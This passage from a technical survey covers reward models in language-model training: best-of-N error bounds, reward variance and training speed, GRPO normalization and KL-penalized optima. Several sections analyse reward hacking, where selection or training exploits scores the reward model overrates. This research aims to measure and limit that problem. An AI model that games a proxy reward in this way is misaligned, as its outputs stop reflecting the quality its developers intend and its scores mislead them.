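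By the reward model's own scores, the selected answer beats a fresh sample from the base policy at most $N/(N+1)$ of the time. The fresh sample and the $N$ candidates are $N+1$ draws from the same policy, so if there are no ties, the fresh sample scores highest with probability $1/(N+1)$.

| N | Maximum density ratio | Maximum KL divergence (nats) | Maximum win rate by the reward model's own scores |
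|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 0.64 | 80% |
| 16 | 16 | 1.84 | 94% |
| 64 | 64 | 3.17 | 98% |

Going from 16 to 64 candidates adds at most about four points to the win rate, but an answer that the reward model overrates can become four times as common. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) cites earlier work showing that best-of-N gives the highest win rate against the base policy for a given KL divergence. That result assumes that the scores used to select an answer also determine which answer wins.

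Moderate values of N can bring large gains even with a rough scorer. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trained a scorer on expert demonstrations, without preference labels or an answer checker. The positive examples were the demonstrations and the policy's answers that reached the same final result, and the negative examples were deliberately corrupted demonstrations and the policy's remaining answers. Choosing among 16 candidates with this scorer improved accuracy by up to 17.4 percentage points.

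### How much the errors can grow

The limit on the density ratio also limits the reward model's average error on selected answers. Write $r^*$ for the true reward, $w(y)$ for the density ratio, and $e$ for the root-mean-square error of the scores on the base policy's answers:

$$e^2 = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{base}}}\big[(r(x,y) - r^*(x,y))^2\big].$$

An average over selected answers equals an average over the base policy's answers weighted by $w$. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then separates the weights from the errors:

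$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_N}|r - r^*| = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}\big[w\,|r - r^*|\big] \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}[w^2]}\; e.$$

Let $w$ be an answer's probability under best-of-N divided by its probability under the base policy, and let $e$ be the reward model's root-mean-square error under the base policy. The average of $w^2$ under the base policy equals the average of $w$ under best-of-N, which is at most $N$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the mean absolute error on selected answers is therefore at most $e\sqrt{N}$.

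If the true reward runs from 0 to 1 and $e$ is 0.1, the limit on the error for best-of-16 is 0.1 × 4 = 0.4. Using the exact distribution instead of the simple cap lowers it to 0.29. Quadrupling N only doubles the limit, so the limit grows much more slowly than the number of candidates.

Measuring $e$ requires the reward model's scores to be on the same scale as the true reward, but best-of-N uses only their order. We can therefore apply whichever increasing transformation of the scores makes $e$ smallest before using the bound. After this transformation, a reward model with badly scaled scores can still have a small $e$ if its order is nearly correct.

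The same reasoning limits the loss compared with a perfect selector. The reward model scores the chosen answer at least as high as the truly best candidate, so the gap between their true rewards is at most the amount by which the model overrates the chosen answer plus the amount by which it underrates the best one. Each of these errors is at most $e\sqrt{N}$ on average, so the expected loss is at most $2e\sqrt{N}$.

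These are worst cases, and the actual error depends on how the errors are distributed across answers. For example, two reward models could both have an $e$ of 0.1. One is off by 0.1 on every answer, so its error on selected answers is 0.1 for any N. The other is right about 99% of answers but overrates the remaining 1% by one point, which places them above all the others. Its average error on selected answers is 0.15 at N = 16, 0.47 at N = 64 and 0.92 at N = 256.

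### Why a large N finds the errors

Suppose that 5% of the base policy's answers to a hard question are correct and score 1. Another 94% are ordinary mistakes that score 0, and the last 1% are persuasive mistakes that score 1.01. Given one correct and one incorrect answer, this reward model picks the correct one 98.9% of the time. Best-of-N succeeds if the candidates include a correct answer and no persuasive mistake:

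| N | At least one correct candidate | At least one persuasive mistake | Returned answer is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% | 5% |
| 4 | 19% | 4% | 18% |
| 16 | 56% | 15% | 48% |
| 35 | 83% | 30% | 59% |
| 64 | 96% | 47% | 51% |
| 256 | nearly 100% | 92% | 8% |

Up to N = 35, extra candidates mostly make it more likely that at least one answer is correct, but after that they mostly make it more likely that a wrong answer gets the highest score. The 1% of answers that determine the result at large N have little effect on an average over ordinary pairs.

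*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) compares reward hacking in best-of-N to the winner's curse in auctions. The highest-scoring candidate tends to be one that the reward model overestimated, just as the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item. Adding more candidates or bidders makes the problem worse.

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) treats best-of-N as a contest between the highest-scoring correct and incorrect answers. If both sets of scores follow normal distributions, reward hacking can occur when the scores of incorrect answers vary widely, even if persuasive mistakes aren't a separate kind of answer.

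For instance, if correct answers have an average score of 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and equally common incorrect answers have an average of 0 with a standard deviation of 1.5, the reward model scores the correct answer higher in 71% of pairs with one of each. Above a score of 3, correct and incorrect answers are equally common, but above 5, incorrect ones are more than ten times as common. Best-of-N mostly compares ordinary scores when N is small, so the reward model helps, but when N is very large it compares scores high enough for the reward model to be misleading.

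### Measured gains and losses

Huang and colleagues measured this with four public reward models and several small language models. They sampled about 20,000 answers to each prompt, drew subsets of 8,192, and used each reward model to select from them. The table gives their results for Mistral 7B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and MATH, a harder set. Each figure is the relative change in accuracy compared with a single sample, so +100% means accuracy doubled. The "pessimistic" columns are for an alternative selection rule the researchers designed.

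| Reward model | GSM8K, best-of-8,192 | GSM8K, pessimistic | MATH, best-of-8,192 | MATH, pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | −12.1% | +4.2% | −20.1% | +10.3% |
| Gemma-RM | +22.5% | +25.4% | +47.5% | +46.2% |
| Llama-RM | +58.3% | +57.3% | +133.1% | +129.6% |
| ArmoRM | +63.7% | +53.2% | +102.1% | +91.4% |

Using OASST, the smallest of the four reward models at 1.4 billion parameters, to choose among 8,192 answers was worse than picking one at random. On GSM8K, accuracy with OASST first rose with N and then fell, as in the gold-score curves of Gao and colleagues. The other three reward models still brought large gains at the same N, so how many candidates is too many depends on the reward model.

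The results on one GSM8K prompt suggest why ArmoRM held up. Of all the answers Gemma 2 2B wrote to that prompt, the one ArmoRM scored highest was correct. With enough candidates, best-of-N would always choose a correct answer to that prompt, even if ArmoRM misordered many pairs of lower-scoring answers.

To create a turning point deliberately, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 answers to one summarization prompt and scored them with a reward model. They defined the true reward as equal to the score, except among the top-scoring answers, where they made it fall as the score rose. When only the top 5% of answers were affected, a tuned, softened form of selection achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N, starting at around 50 candidates. Because they built the error in, the result shows how early a small flaw can matter but doesn't show how common such flaws are.

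Their second experiment used errors that arose from training. They trained reward models with 44 million parameters on labels from a stronger reward model, in some cases after corrupting 25% of the labels. The trained models ranked 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. In some runs, true reward rose and then fell as N increased. When a reward model disagreed with the true reward throughout, the base policy did best with no selection.

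They also state a theorem that, as N grows, the average true reward either moves in one direction or changes direction exactly once. If it changes direction, it usually rises and then falls, but it can also fall first and recover later. The theorem is stated for any bounded true reward, but it doesn't hold that generally. Suppose that the correct answers lie between the 60th and 80th percentiles of the scores and in the top 0.1%. Best-of-N is then right 20% of the time at N = 1, 30% at N = 3, 3% at N = 20 and 63% at N = 1,000, so its accuracy changes direction twice. The conclusion holds if true reward changes direction at most once as the score rises. Without that assumption, a developer who sees performance fall after some N can't be sure that it will keep falling.

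### Coverage and the choice of N

Huang and colleagues turn the trade-off into a general bound. They compare best-of-N with a better policy $\pi^*$ and call the difference in average true reward the regret. The regret depends partly on coverage, which describes how readily the base policy produces the answers that the better policy would give. They measure it by

$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

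A low value means good coverage. If 5% of the base policy's answers are correct, and the better policy samples only from those, each correct answer becomes 20 times as likely and $C$ is 20. If true rewards lie between 0 and 1, and N is large enough relative to $C$, the regret of best-of-N is at most a constant times

$$\frac{C \log(1/e)}{N} + e\sqrt{N}.$$

The first term falls as $N$ grows because a good answer is more likely to be among the candidates. The second term is the error bound derived above. The best $N$ grows with $C$ and shrinks with $e$, so a developer should sample more when good answers are rare and less when the reward model is poor.

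Even at the best N, the regret can be on the order of $e^{2/3}$, and the researchers prove that no better rate is possible for best-of-N in general. The best rate any method could achieve is proportional to $e$. Ignoring constants and coverage, reducing $e$ to 0.001 would bring an ideal method's regret down to about 0.001 but might leave best-of-N's at 0.01.

Best-of-N does nearly as well as an ideal method when $\pi^*$ raises no single answer's probability by much more than the average ratio $C$. This holds for tasks where answers are either right or wrong, because a policy that samples only correct answers can raise all their probabilities by the same factor. The theory therefore predicts that cleverer methods will have little advantage on GSM8K and MATH, and a larger one on tasks where answers differ by degree, as written proofs do in quality. The researchers left the second prediction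 for later work.

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) repeats the analysis with win rate instead of average true reward. Its bound also has a coverage term and a reward-hacking term that grows with N, so the danger of a large N doesn't come just from the choice of measure.

The best N is hard to find because it varies between prompts and usually can't be determined from the scores alone. HedgeTune, a procedure from Khalaf and colleagues, finds the turning point from a sample of answers with both reward-model scores and true rewards. For the example with persuasive mistakes, their condition gives N = 35. The true rewards can come from a more expensive judge, but a developer has to obtain them at least once.

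*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* proposes a stopping rule that needs only the reward model's scores. The rule assumes that the scores of correct and incorrect answers form distinguishable groups and that correct answers score higher on average, so it is least reliable when the reward model is worst.

### Softened and pessimistic selection

Another response is soft best-of-N, which doesn't always take the top candidate. It draws one of the N candidates at random, with probability proportional to $\exp(\lambda r)$, where $r$ is the candidate's score. At $\lambda = 0$ every candidate is equally likely, and as $\lambda$ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-N. With scores of 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 and $\lambda = 5$, it returns the top candidate 63% of the time and the runner-up 23% of the time.

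Softening the selection makes it depend on the scale of the scores. If the same four scores were ten times as large, the top candidate would be chosen more than 99.99% of the time. Khalaf and colleagues avoid this by converting scores to percentiles before tuning $\lambda$.

Best-of-Poisson is a variant of best-of-N that draws the number of candidates from a Poisson distribution, adds one, and keeps the candidate with the highest reward. When scores are expressed as percentiles, its KL divergence from the original model is within 0.007 nats of the minimum possible for the same average score. It therefore approximates the optimum of the KL-penalized objective used in RLHF, without any training.

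The pessimistic rule of Huang and colleagues separates the computing budget from the strength of selection. It aims to return answer $y$ with probability

$$\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\,\max\left\{0,\; \frac{r(x,y) - \lambda(x)}{\beta}\right\},$$

where $\beta$ controls caution and $\lambda(x)$ is now a threshold that makes the probabilities sum to one. The algorithm samples N answers to estimate the threshold. It then goes through samples in turn, accepting each with a probability proportional to the second factor, and returns the first one accepted. For a given $\beta$, this factor has a ceiling that doesn't rise with N, so extra samples only make the approximation more exact.

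In the example with persuasive mistakes, pessimistic selection with a $\beta$ of 0.06 gives correct answers about 83% of the time once N is large, compared with a peak of 59% for best-of-N. It does better because it treats scores of 1 and 1.01 as nearly equal, so it usually selects the correct answers, which are more common. If the persuasive mistakes scored 3 instead of 1.01, its accuracy would drop to 56%. Pessimistic selection therefore depends on the size of the reward model's errors, which ordinary best-of-N ignores.

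In the Mistral results, pessimism prevented the losses with OASST but gave up about ten points of improvement with ArmoRM. The paper suggests that pessimism is too cautious when a reward model already underrates doubtful answers. The comparison somewhat favors pessimism, because $\beta$ was tuned while N was fixed at 8,192 for best-of-N. With a well-chosen N, the two methods performed similarly. The practical advantage of pessimism is that choosing too large an N does less damage.

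*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) takes a different approach to pessimistic selection, drawing on reinforcement learning methods for encouraging exploration. It uses a single reward model and doesn't retrain it.

### Computing costs and missing answers

Best-of-16 generates 16 answers for each prompt, whereas a trained policy generates only one. The number of candidates needed also rises steeply with distance from the base policy. By the formula above, reaching a KL divergence of 10 nats would take about 60,000 candidates. The compute required keeps most uses of best-of-N close enough to the base policy that a moderately good reward model is safe.

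Some variants of best-of-N need less compute. Beirami and colleagues point to speculative rejection, which speeds up best-of-N, and to blockwise selection, which chooses among candidate continuations one block at a time. Blockwise selection generally needs only a tenth as many candidates to reach a similar balance of reward and KL divergence.

Best-of-N cannot produce an answer to which the base policy gives zero probability, and it needs many samples to find a rare one. If the policy solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, even a perfect reward model needs 693 candidates for a 50% chance of returning a solution, and about 3,000 for a 95% chance. Best-of-N can raise the probability of any answer, excellent or harmful, by at most a factor of N, so best-of-16 can raise that policy's success rate to at most 1.6%.

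## Why correct rankings can still give a weak training signal

Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, but a policy gradient update also depends on how far apart they are. A reward model can therefore rank every answer correctly and still train a policy very slowly if it gives nearly equal scores to the answers the policy usually writes.

### The gradient for three answers

Suppose a policy answers a prompt with A, B or C, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A softmax computes these probabilities from three adjustable numbers $\theta_i$, called logits:

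$$\pi_i = \frac{e^{\theta_i}}{\sum_j e^{\theta_j}}.$$

The average score is $J = \sum_j \pi_j r_j$. Raising $\theta_i$ slightly increases $\pi_i$ at a rate of $\pi_i(1-\pi_i)$ and reduces every other $\pi_j$ at a rate of $\pi_i\pi_j$. Adding up the effects on the average score gives

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta_i} = \pi_i\,(r_i - J).$$

Now compare two reward models, one with widely spaced scores and one with scores close together:

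| Answer | Probability | Wide score | Gradient | Narrow score | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | −0.175 | 0.49 | −0.0035 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | +0.045 | 0.50 | +0.0009 |
| C | 0.2 | 1 | +0.130 | 0.51 | +0.0026 |

Both reward models rank C above B and B above A, so best-of-N selects the same response with either. The gradient is exactly 50 times smaller with the narrow scores. After one update with a learning rate of 1, the probability of C rises from 20% to 23.7% with the wide scores, but only to 20.07% with the narrow ones.

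If the objective includes a KL penalty, the narrow scores also change the optimal policy. With a $\beta$ of 0.05, that policy gives C more than 99.99% of the time under the wide scores and 26% of the time under the narrow ones.

### When rescaling fails

Subtracting 0.49 from the narrow scores and then multiplying by 50 turns them into the wide scores. This fully fixes the weak training signal if these three answers are the only ones.

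Now suppose the policy also gives a terrible answer, D, 1% of the time, and the other three keep their relative frequencies. The reward model correctly ranks D last, with a score of −0.49. The scores now span one point, so rescaling them to the range from 0 to 1 only shifts them, to 0.98, 0.99 and 1.00 for A, B and C, and 0 for D. The gap between D and A takes up 98% of the range. The gradient is about −0.0098 for D and positive for all three common answers, including A, the worst of them, so training mostly suppresses an answer that the policy rarely gives.

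Dividing by the standard deviation of the scores doesn't solve the problem either, because D accounts for over 99% of the variance. After the division, the gap between A and C is still about 13 times narrower than with the wide scores. But if the policy gave D only once in a million responses, D would barely affect the standard deviation, and the division would restore almost the full gradient.

Differences between prompts can use up the score range in the same way. If a reward model scores all answers to easy questions near 1 and all answers to hard questions near 0, its scores vary widely overall but barely differ between answers to the same question. Adam, the standard optimizer, doesn't correct for this. It rescales gradients automatically, which would largely cancel a shrinkage that affected every prompt equally. But *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*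 (2023) points out that Adam works on the gradient of a whole batch, so prompts whose answers get nearly equal scores still contribute almost nothing compared with the others.

### Reward variance and training time

Razin and colleagues measure the separation between scores by their variance over the policy's answers to a prompt:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi}[r(x,y')]\big)^2\Big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)^2\Big].$$

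The second form is half the average squared difference between the rewards of two answers drawn independently from the policy. Each answer counts in proportion to its probability, so a reward model can score excellent answers far above terrible ones and still have low reward variance for a policy that writes neither. The reward variance is 0.1525 for the wide scores above and 0.000061 for the narrow ones, a ratio of 2,500.

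In the three-answer case, the sizes of the gradient entries add up to the average distance between a score and the mean. This can never exceed the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance. For the wide scores, the average distance is 0.35 and the standard deviation is 0.39. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* shows that, similarly, when the standard deviation of a language model's scores for a prompt is small, the expected gradient for that prompt is close to zero. The same holds under PPO.

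A small gradient at the start doesn't by itself prove that training will be slow, because the gradient might grow quickly once training begins. Razin and colleagues rule this out by showing that the higher derivatives of the objective are also small when reward variance is low. Let $t_\gamma$ be the training time needed to raise the average reward on a prompt by $\gamma$, and let $V$ be the starting policy's reward variance, averaged over the training prompts. Then

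$$t_\gamma \ge C\, V^{-1/3}.$$

The bound holds whichever reward one measures, including the true reward. If $V$ is 1,000 times smaller, the minimum time is ten times as long. For the two sets of scores above, the minimum time differs by a factor of about 14, well below the 50-fold difference in the gradients. The bound is looser because the theorem covers any language model that generates one token at a time, sampling each from a softmax. For a *tabular* policy, in which every complete answer has its own logit as in the example, the proofs use a bound that grows as $V^{-1/2}$, which gives a factor of 50.

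The constant $C$ depends on the strength of the KL penalty, the maximum answer length, how strongly the logits respond to changes in the network's weights, and $\gamma$. It is inversely proportional to the square of the maximum length, so the experiments' 512-token limit alone divides the bound by about 262,000. The bound therefore can't be used to forecast how long a run will take. It guarantees that progress is slow when variance is low, but high variance doesn't guarantee fast progress, since a reward model can give answers very different rewards and still rank them wrongly.

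In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) measured the effect while training language model agents on multi-step tasks. They sorted prompts into six equal groups by reward variance. The gradient from the rewards grew steadily with reward variance, while the gradient from the KL penalty and a bonus for varied output was the same size in every group. On low-variance prompts, therefore, most of the update is unrelated to which answers are better. Updating only on the highest-variance prompts consistently improved performance in their experiments.

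### Accuracy without speed

Razin and colleagues prove that accuracy can't make up for low variance. For any starting policy, there is a reward model that orders every pair of answers correctly, yet training with it takes arbitrarily long to improve the true reward by a given amount. One such model gives nearly equal scores, in the correct order, to all the answers that the policy has a realistic chance of writing.

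For the same policy, another reward model gets nearly every pair wrong but trains the policy much faster. It gives one good answer a far higher score than the rest and reverses the order of all the others. If there are 1,000 possible answers, it orders at most 0.2% of pairs correctly. Policy gradient still finds the good answer in time at most proportional to the inverse of that answer's starting probability. A reranker using this reward model would return the worst candidate whenever the good answer was missing from the sample, whereas the perfectly accurate model would be ideal for reranking.

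These are extreme cases. The full theorem is that, at almost any level of accuracy, some reward models train policies quickly and others slowly. The researchers don't conclude that accurate reward models train policies badly.

Another theorem shows that no ranking of reward models is right for every policy. For example, two reward models might each give a high score to a different good answer and the same low score to everything else. A policy that often writes the first answer and almost never writes the second will learn quickly from the reward model that favors the first, and very slowly from the other. The reverse is true for a policy that often writes the second answer and almost never writes the first. Differences in reward variance may contribute to the lineage effect in the RewardBench 2 runs.

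The theorems assume exact gradients and infinitely small steps, whereas real training estimates gradients from a few sampled answers. The results about accuracy and about different policies also assume tabular policies, in which what is learned about one answer does not carry over to similar answers. Their guarantees of fast training also require a sufficiently weak KL penalty.

### The Pythia experiment

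To test the theory on real language models, Razin and colleagues trained the open model Pythia 2.8B using RLOO with two sampled answers per prompt. They used the five reward models described earlier, which differed in how many of their training pairs came from the base policy. For comparison, they also trained directly on ArmoRM, which served as the true reward, and on a "flat" version of ArmoRM that ranked answers the same way but scored them closer together.

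| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% base-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Flat ArmoRM | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM (true reward) | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The flat model raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models did, including the one with 66.0% accuracy on the policy's own answers and a variance of 0.630. In the first couple of epochs, training on a proxy could raise the true reward faster than training on the true reward.

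The advantage didn't last, because the true reward leveled off sooner with the less accurate models, and with enough training it could fall because of reward hacking. Policies trained with accurate models also moved less from the base policy to reach a given true reward. A developer planning a short run might therefore prefer a high-variance proxy, but one planning a long run would need to worry more about accuracy.

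The researchers built the flat model for this experiment by multiplying ArmoRM's scores by 0.001 on half the training prompts and leaving the rest unchanged. The policy therefore received almost no signal from half the prompts and a fairly normal one from the others, which is a bit like training on half the data. Varying the share of prompts and the scaling factor didn't change the trends much. The experiment shows what happens when an accurate reward model is flat, but not how often ordinary training produces one.

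The comparison with unmodified ArmoRM is more persuasive on that point, since ArmoRM is a public reward model that nobody flattened. Its within-prompt variance is low because its scores vary mostly between prompts. The researchers put all the reward models on a common scale by dividing each one's scores by their standard deviation across 5,000 answers to 500 prompts. This makes the total variance 1, so a within-prompt variance of 0.256 means that roughly three quarters of ArmoRM's variation was between prompts. RLOO compares answers to the same prompt, so the between-prompt variation didn't help train the policy, but it did increase the standard deviation and so shrink the within-prompt differences. For the proxy with a within-prompt variance of 0.630, only about 37% of the variation was between prompts.

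### What the correlations support

After one epoch, the researchers correlated the properties of six reward models with the increase in reward:

| Property | Pearson correlation with increase in the reward model's own score | Pearson correlation with increase in true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.982 | 0.834 |
| Accuracy on the policy's answers | −0.762 | −0.283 |
| Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers | −0.933 | −0.507 |
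| Variance and accuracy averaged | 0.676 | 0.940 |

The 0.982 correlation is partly a result of how the reward increase is measured. Each reward model's increase is in its own normalized units, so the same change in the policy produces a larger increase under a reward model whose scores are more spread out within prompts. The correlations with true reward avoid this problem because they use the same scale for every run. The negative correlations for accuracy come largely from including the flat model, which has perfect accuracy but trained the policy slowly, so they don't suggest that accuracy is harmful.

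Among the five proxies, variance and accuracy on the policy's answers both fell with the share of base-policy pairs, so those five runs can't separate the two explanations. Reward models that did well on UltraFeedback but badly on the policy's own answers trained the policy poorly and tended to cause reward hacking, as one would expect from either explanation. Either way, a developer should test a reward model on answers sampled from the policy it will train.

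The correlation between variance and true reward was weaker in three replications with Pythia 1B. It was 0.409 in the replication closest to the original experiment, 0.391 with a different reward model as the gold standard, and 0.259 when the researchers fine-tuned the starting policy on UltraFeedback. In the last case, the five proxies had variances between 0.685 and 0.755, too similar to distinguish them well. Averaging variance with accuracy raised the correlation to 0.892 and 0.732 in the first two replications, but only to 0.286 in the third. Variance seems useful for spotting a reward model that will train a policy slowly, but it is a poor basis for choosing among reward models with similar variances.

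### Public reward models and different policies

Razin and colleagues also trained several policies with four public reward models. The table shows the increase in true reward for the three smallest policies:

| Reward model | RewardBench score | Pythia 1B | Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuned | Llama 3.2 1B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 90.9 | 0.148 | 0.278 | 0.124 |
| GRM-Gemma-2-2B | 88.4 | 0.176 | 0.280 | 0.105 |
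| RM-Tulu-V2-8B | 74.5 | 0.173 | 0.320 | 0.097 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 65.4 | 0.108 | 0.274 | 0.101 |

Each policy improved most with a different reward model, as the theory allows, although the top two results for Pythia are too close to separate. This pattern didn't hold for three larger policies of about 3 billion parameters. All three improved most with GRM-Llama-3.2-3B, which also had the highest RewardBench score, although in one case its lead was within the noise.

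RM-Gemma-2B shows the risk of choosing a reward model by variance alone. Of the four reward models, it had the highest variance for every policy and the lowest accuracy on every policy's answers. When it was used to train Pythia 2.8B, the reward it assigned rose by 0.583, the most of the four, but the true reward rose by only 0.094, the least.

### What GRPO's normalization repairs

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used policy gradient method, has a form of rescaling built in. It samples a group of $G$ answers to each prompt and gives answer $i$ the advantage

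$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s},$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's mean score and $s$ its standard deviation. The advantage takes the place of the score in the policy gradient. If a group contains one each of A, B and C, the advantages are the same for the wide and narrow scores. The 50-fold difference disappears.

GRPO rescales rewards separately for each prompt, so differences between prompts no longer take up part of the reward range. A rare bad answer matters only in groups where it appears. If D makes up 1% of answers and each group has eight, about 8% of groups contain it. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) shows that as one score in a group falls without limit, its advantage approaches $-(G-1)/\sqrt{G}$ and all the others approach $+1/\sqrt{G}$. In a group of eight, these limits are −2.47 and +0.35, so the seven ordinary answers receive almost the same upward push, whatever their order.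 But most groups don't contain D, and in those, dividing by the group's standard deviation spreads out the ordinary answers' scores, which ordinary rescaling could not do.

It can't create a contrast that the sample lacks. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, study scores of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If $k$ of the $G$ answers are correct, the size of the GRPO update is proportional to

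$$s = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}.$$

Dividing by $s$, the standard deviation of a group's rewards, makes the update proportional to $s$ instead of $s^2$. A group of eight answers has an $s$ of 0.50 if four are correct and 0.33 if one is correct, so the division narrows the difference between the two groups' updates without removing it. If all eight answers are right or all are wrong, the update is zero. On Big-Math, a dataset of about 216,000 problems with recorded success rates, this would happen in 44% of groups of eight.

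Low variance can have two causes. The gaps between scores may be small, in which case dividing by the standard deviation enlarges them. Or the policy may rarely produce an answer that scores differently from the rest, and then the remedy is more samples or a better starting policy.

### Small gaps and unreliable scores

Restoring the size of small gaps helps only if the gaps reflect real differences in answer quality. Suppose a group of eight has seven equal scores and one that is higher by $\delta$. The advantages are +2.47 for the higher answer and −0.35 for the others, whether $\delta$ is 1 or 0.0001. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) makes this calculation for recommendation systems and notes that when the gaps are about as small as the errors in the scores, the advantages keep their full size but chance determines their signs. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays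 a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two answers per prompt, dividing by the standard deviation preserves only which score was higher.

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) describes the trade-off by treating each score as the true value plus independent noise, the same model as for randomly flipped labels. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, it makes up less than 0.1% of the variance for the wide scores above but 62% for the narrow ones. The mostly random update from the narrow prompt is tiny and does little damage unless the division makes it count as much as the reliable update from the wide prompt.

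Multiplying all the scores by a constant has a similar drawback. Razin and colleagues warn that it amplifies noise in the estimated gradient. It also didn't change the main trends in their preliminary experiments.

Systematic errors are worse than noise here because they don't average out over many answers. If answers often share a feature that the reward model slightly overrates, GRPO can turn a preference of a hundredth of a point into a full-sized push toward that feature at every update.

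### Evidence for and against the division

The case for dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards is strongest when an automatic checker marks answers right or wrong. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Liang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the objective for a prompt curves less when its reward variance is low, so the policy can safely take the larger step that division provides. Dividing also gives a better convergence guarantee if the standard deviation averages below 0.4 over prompts and training steps. In the paper's mathematics experiments, dividing helped policies with 1.5 billion parameters but made no statistically detectable difference at 7 billion. The theory assumes exact gradients and error-free scores, so it doesn't cover a noisy reward model.

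Even with checked answers, dividing by the group's standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that are very easy or very hard for the policy, as *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) shows. The paper proposes dropping the division. *Part I* (2025), a comparison of training techniques for mathematical reasoning, found that dropping it made training more stable on easy problems, where nearly all the scores were soon the same, and made little difference on hard ones. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) reports only a marginal advantage for dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch, and *Magistral* (2025) found no significant difference between dividing by group, dividing by minibatch and not dividing at all.

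With learned or finely graded scores, the evidence favors dropping the division. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* tested this on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with a Bradley-Terry reward model. Without the division, the policy's length-controlled win rate rose from 48.7% to 52.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat benchmark judged by a language model, and its score on ArenaHard's creative writing prompts rose from 61.1 to 68.1. Dropping the division had little effect on mathematics with right-or-wrong scores, as expected from the noise explanation.

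*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) also found faster improvement and higher peak rewards without the division, though its version multiplied every advantage by 6, which also changed the overall step size. *CUA-Gym* (2026), which trains agents to operate computers, turned the division off in its large training runs because it adds noise when nearly all attempts at a task succeed or nearly all fail.

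Dividing by the standard deviation of a whole batch puts the scores on a common scale but keeps the differences in spread between prompts, so a prompt with tiny gaps between its scores still gets a small update. This protects the policy from noise, but it brings back the slow learning that Razin and colleagues describe whenever those gaps are correct. A developer can't tell from the scores alone whether small gaps are correct or noise, so choosing a normalization well requires a separate estimate of how reliable they are.

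In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained image generators with GRPO and found that reward models gave similar images almost identical scores. Dividing by the standard deviation of each group's scores then magnified the small differences. The scores kept rising while the images became oversaturated or unnaturally dark. To judge similar images more reliably, they had a second kind of model compare every pair of images in a group, and used each image's share of wins as its reward. Training became more stable, and results on their own benchmark improved by 5.84%.

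Win shares have a large variance by design. If the comparisons are consistent, eight images always receive 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1, whether they differ greatly or hardly at all. The method therefore discards the size of the gaps as completely as the division does. Its success depends on the comparison model judging close pairs better than the original reward model does. The experiment changed both the reward model and the form of the reward, so the improvement can't be attributed to either change alone.

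## What happens to reward errors as the policy moves

A reward model can score the base policy's usual answers accurately but be badly wrong about answers the base policy almost never writes. Best-of-N keeps those answers rare because it makes none of them more than N times as likely. Training under a KL penalty has no such fixed limit, so errors on answers that were too rare to matter at the start can come to determine what the policy writes.

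### The optimum of the penalized objective

The optimal policy under the KL penalty, as in the earlier two-answer case, multiplies each answer's base probability by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and rescales:

$$\pi_\beta(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

The policy $\pi_\beta$ is the optimum because, for a single prompt, the penalized objective equals $\beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\beta)$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi_\beta$. Statisticians call $\pi_\beta$ an exponentially tilted distribution.

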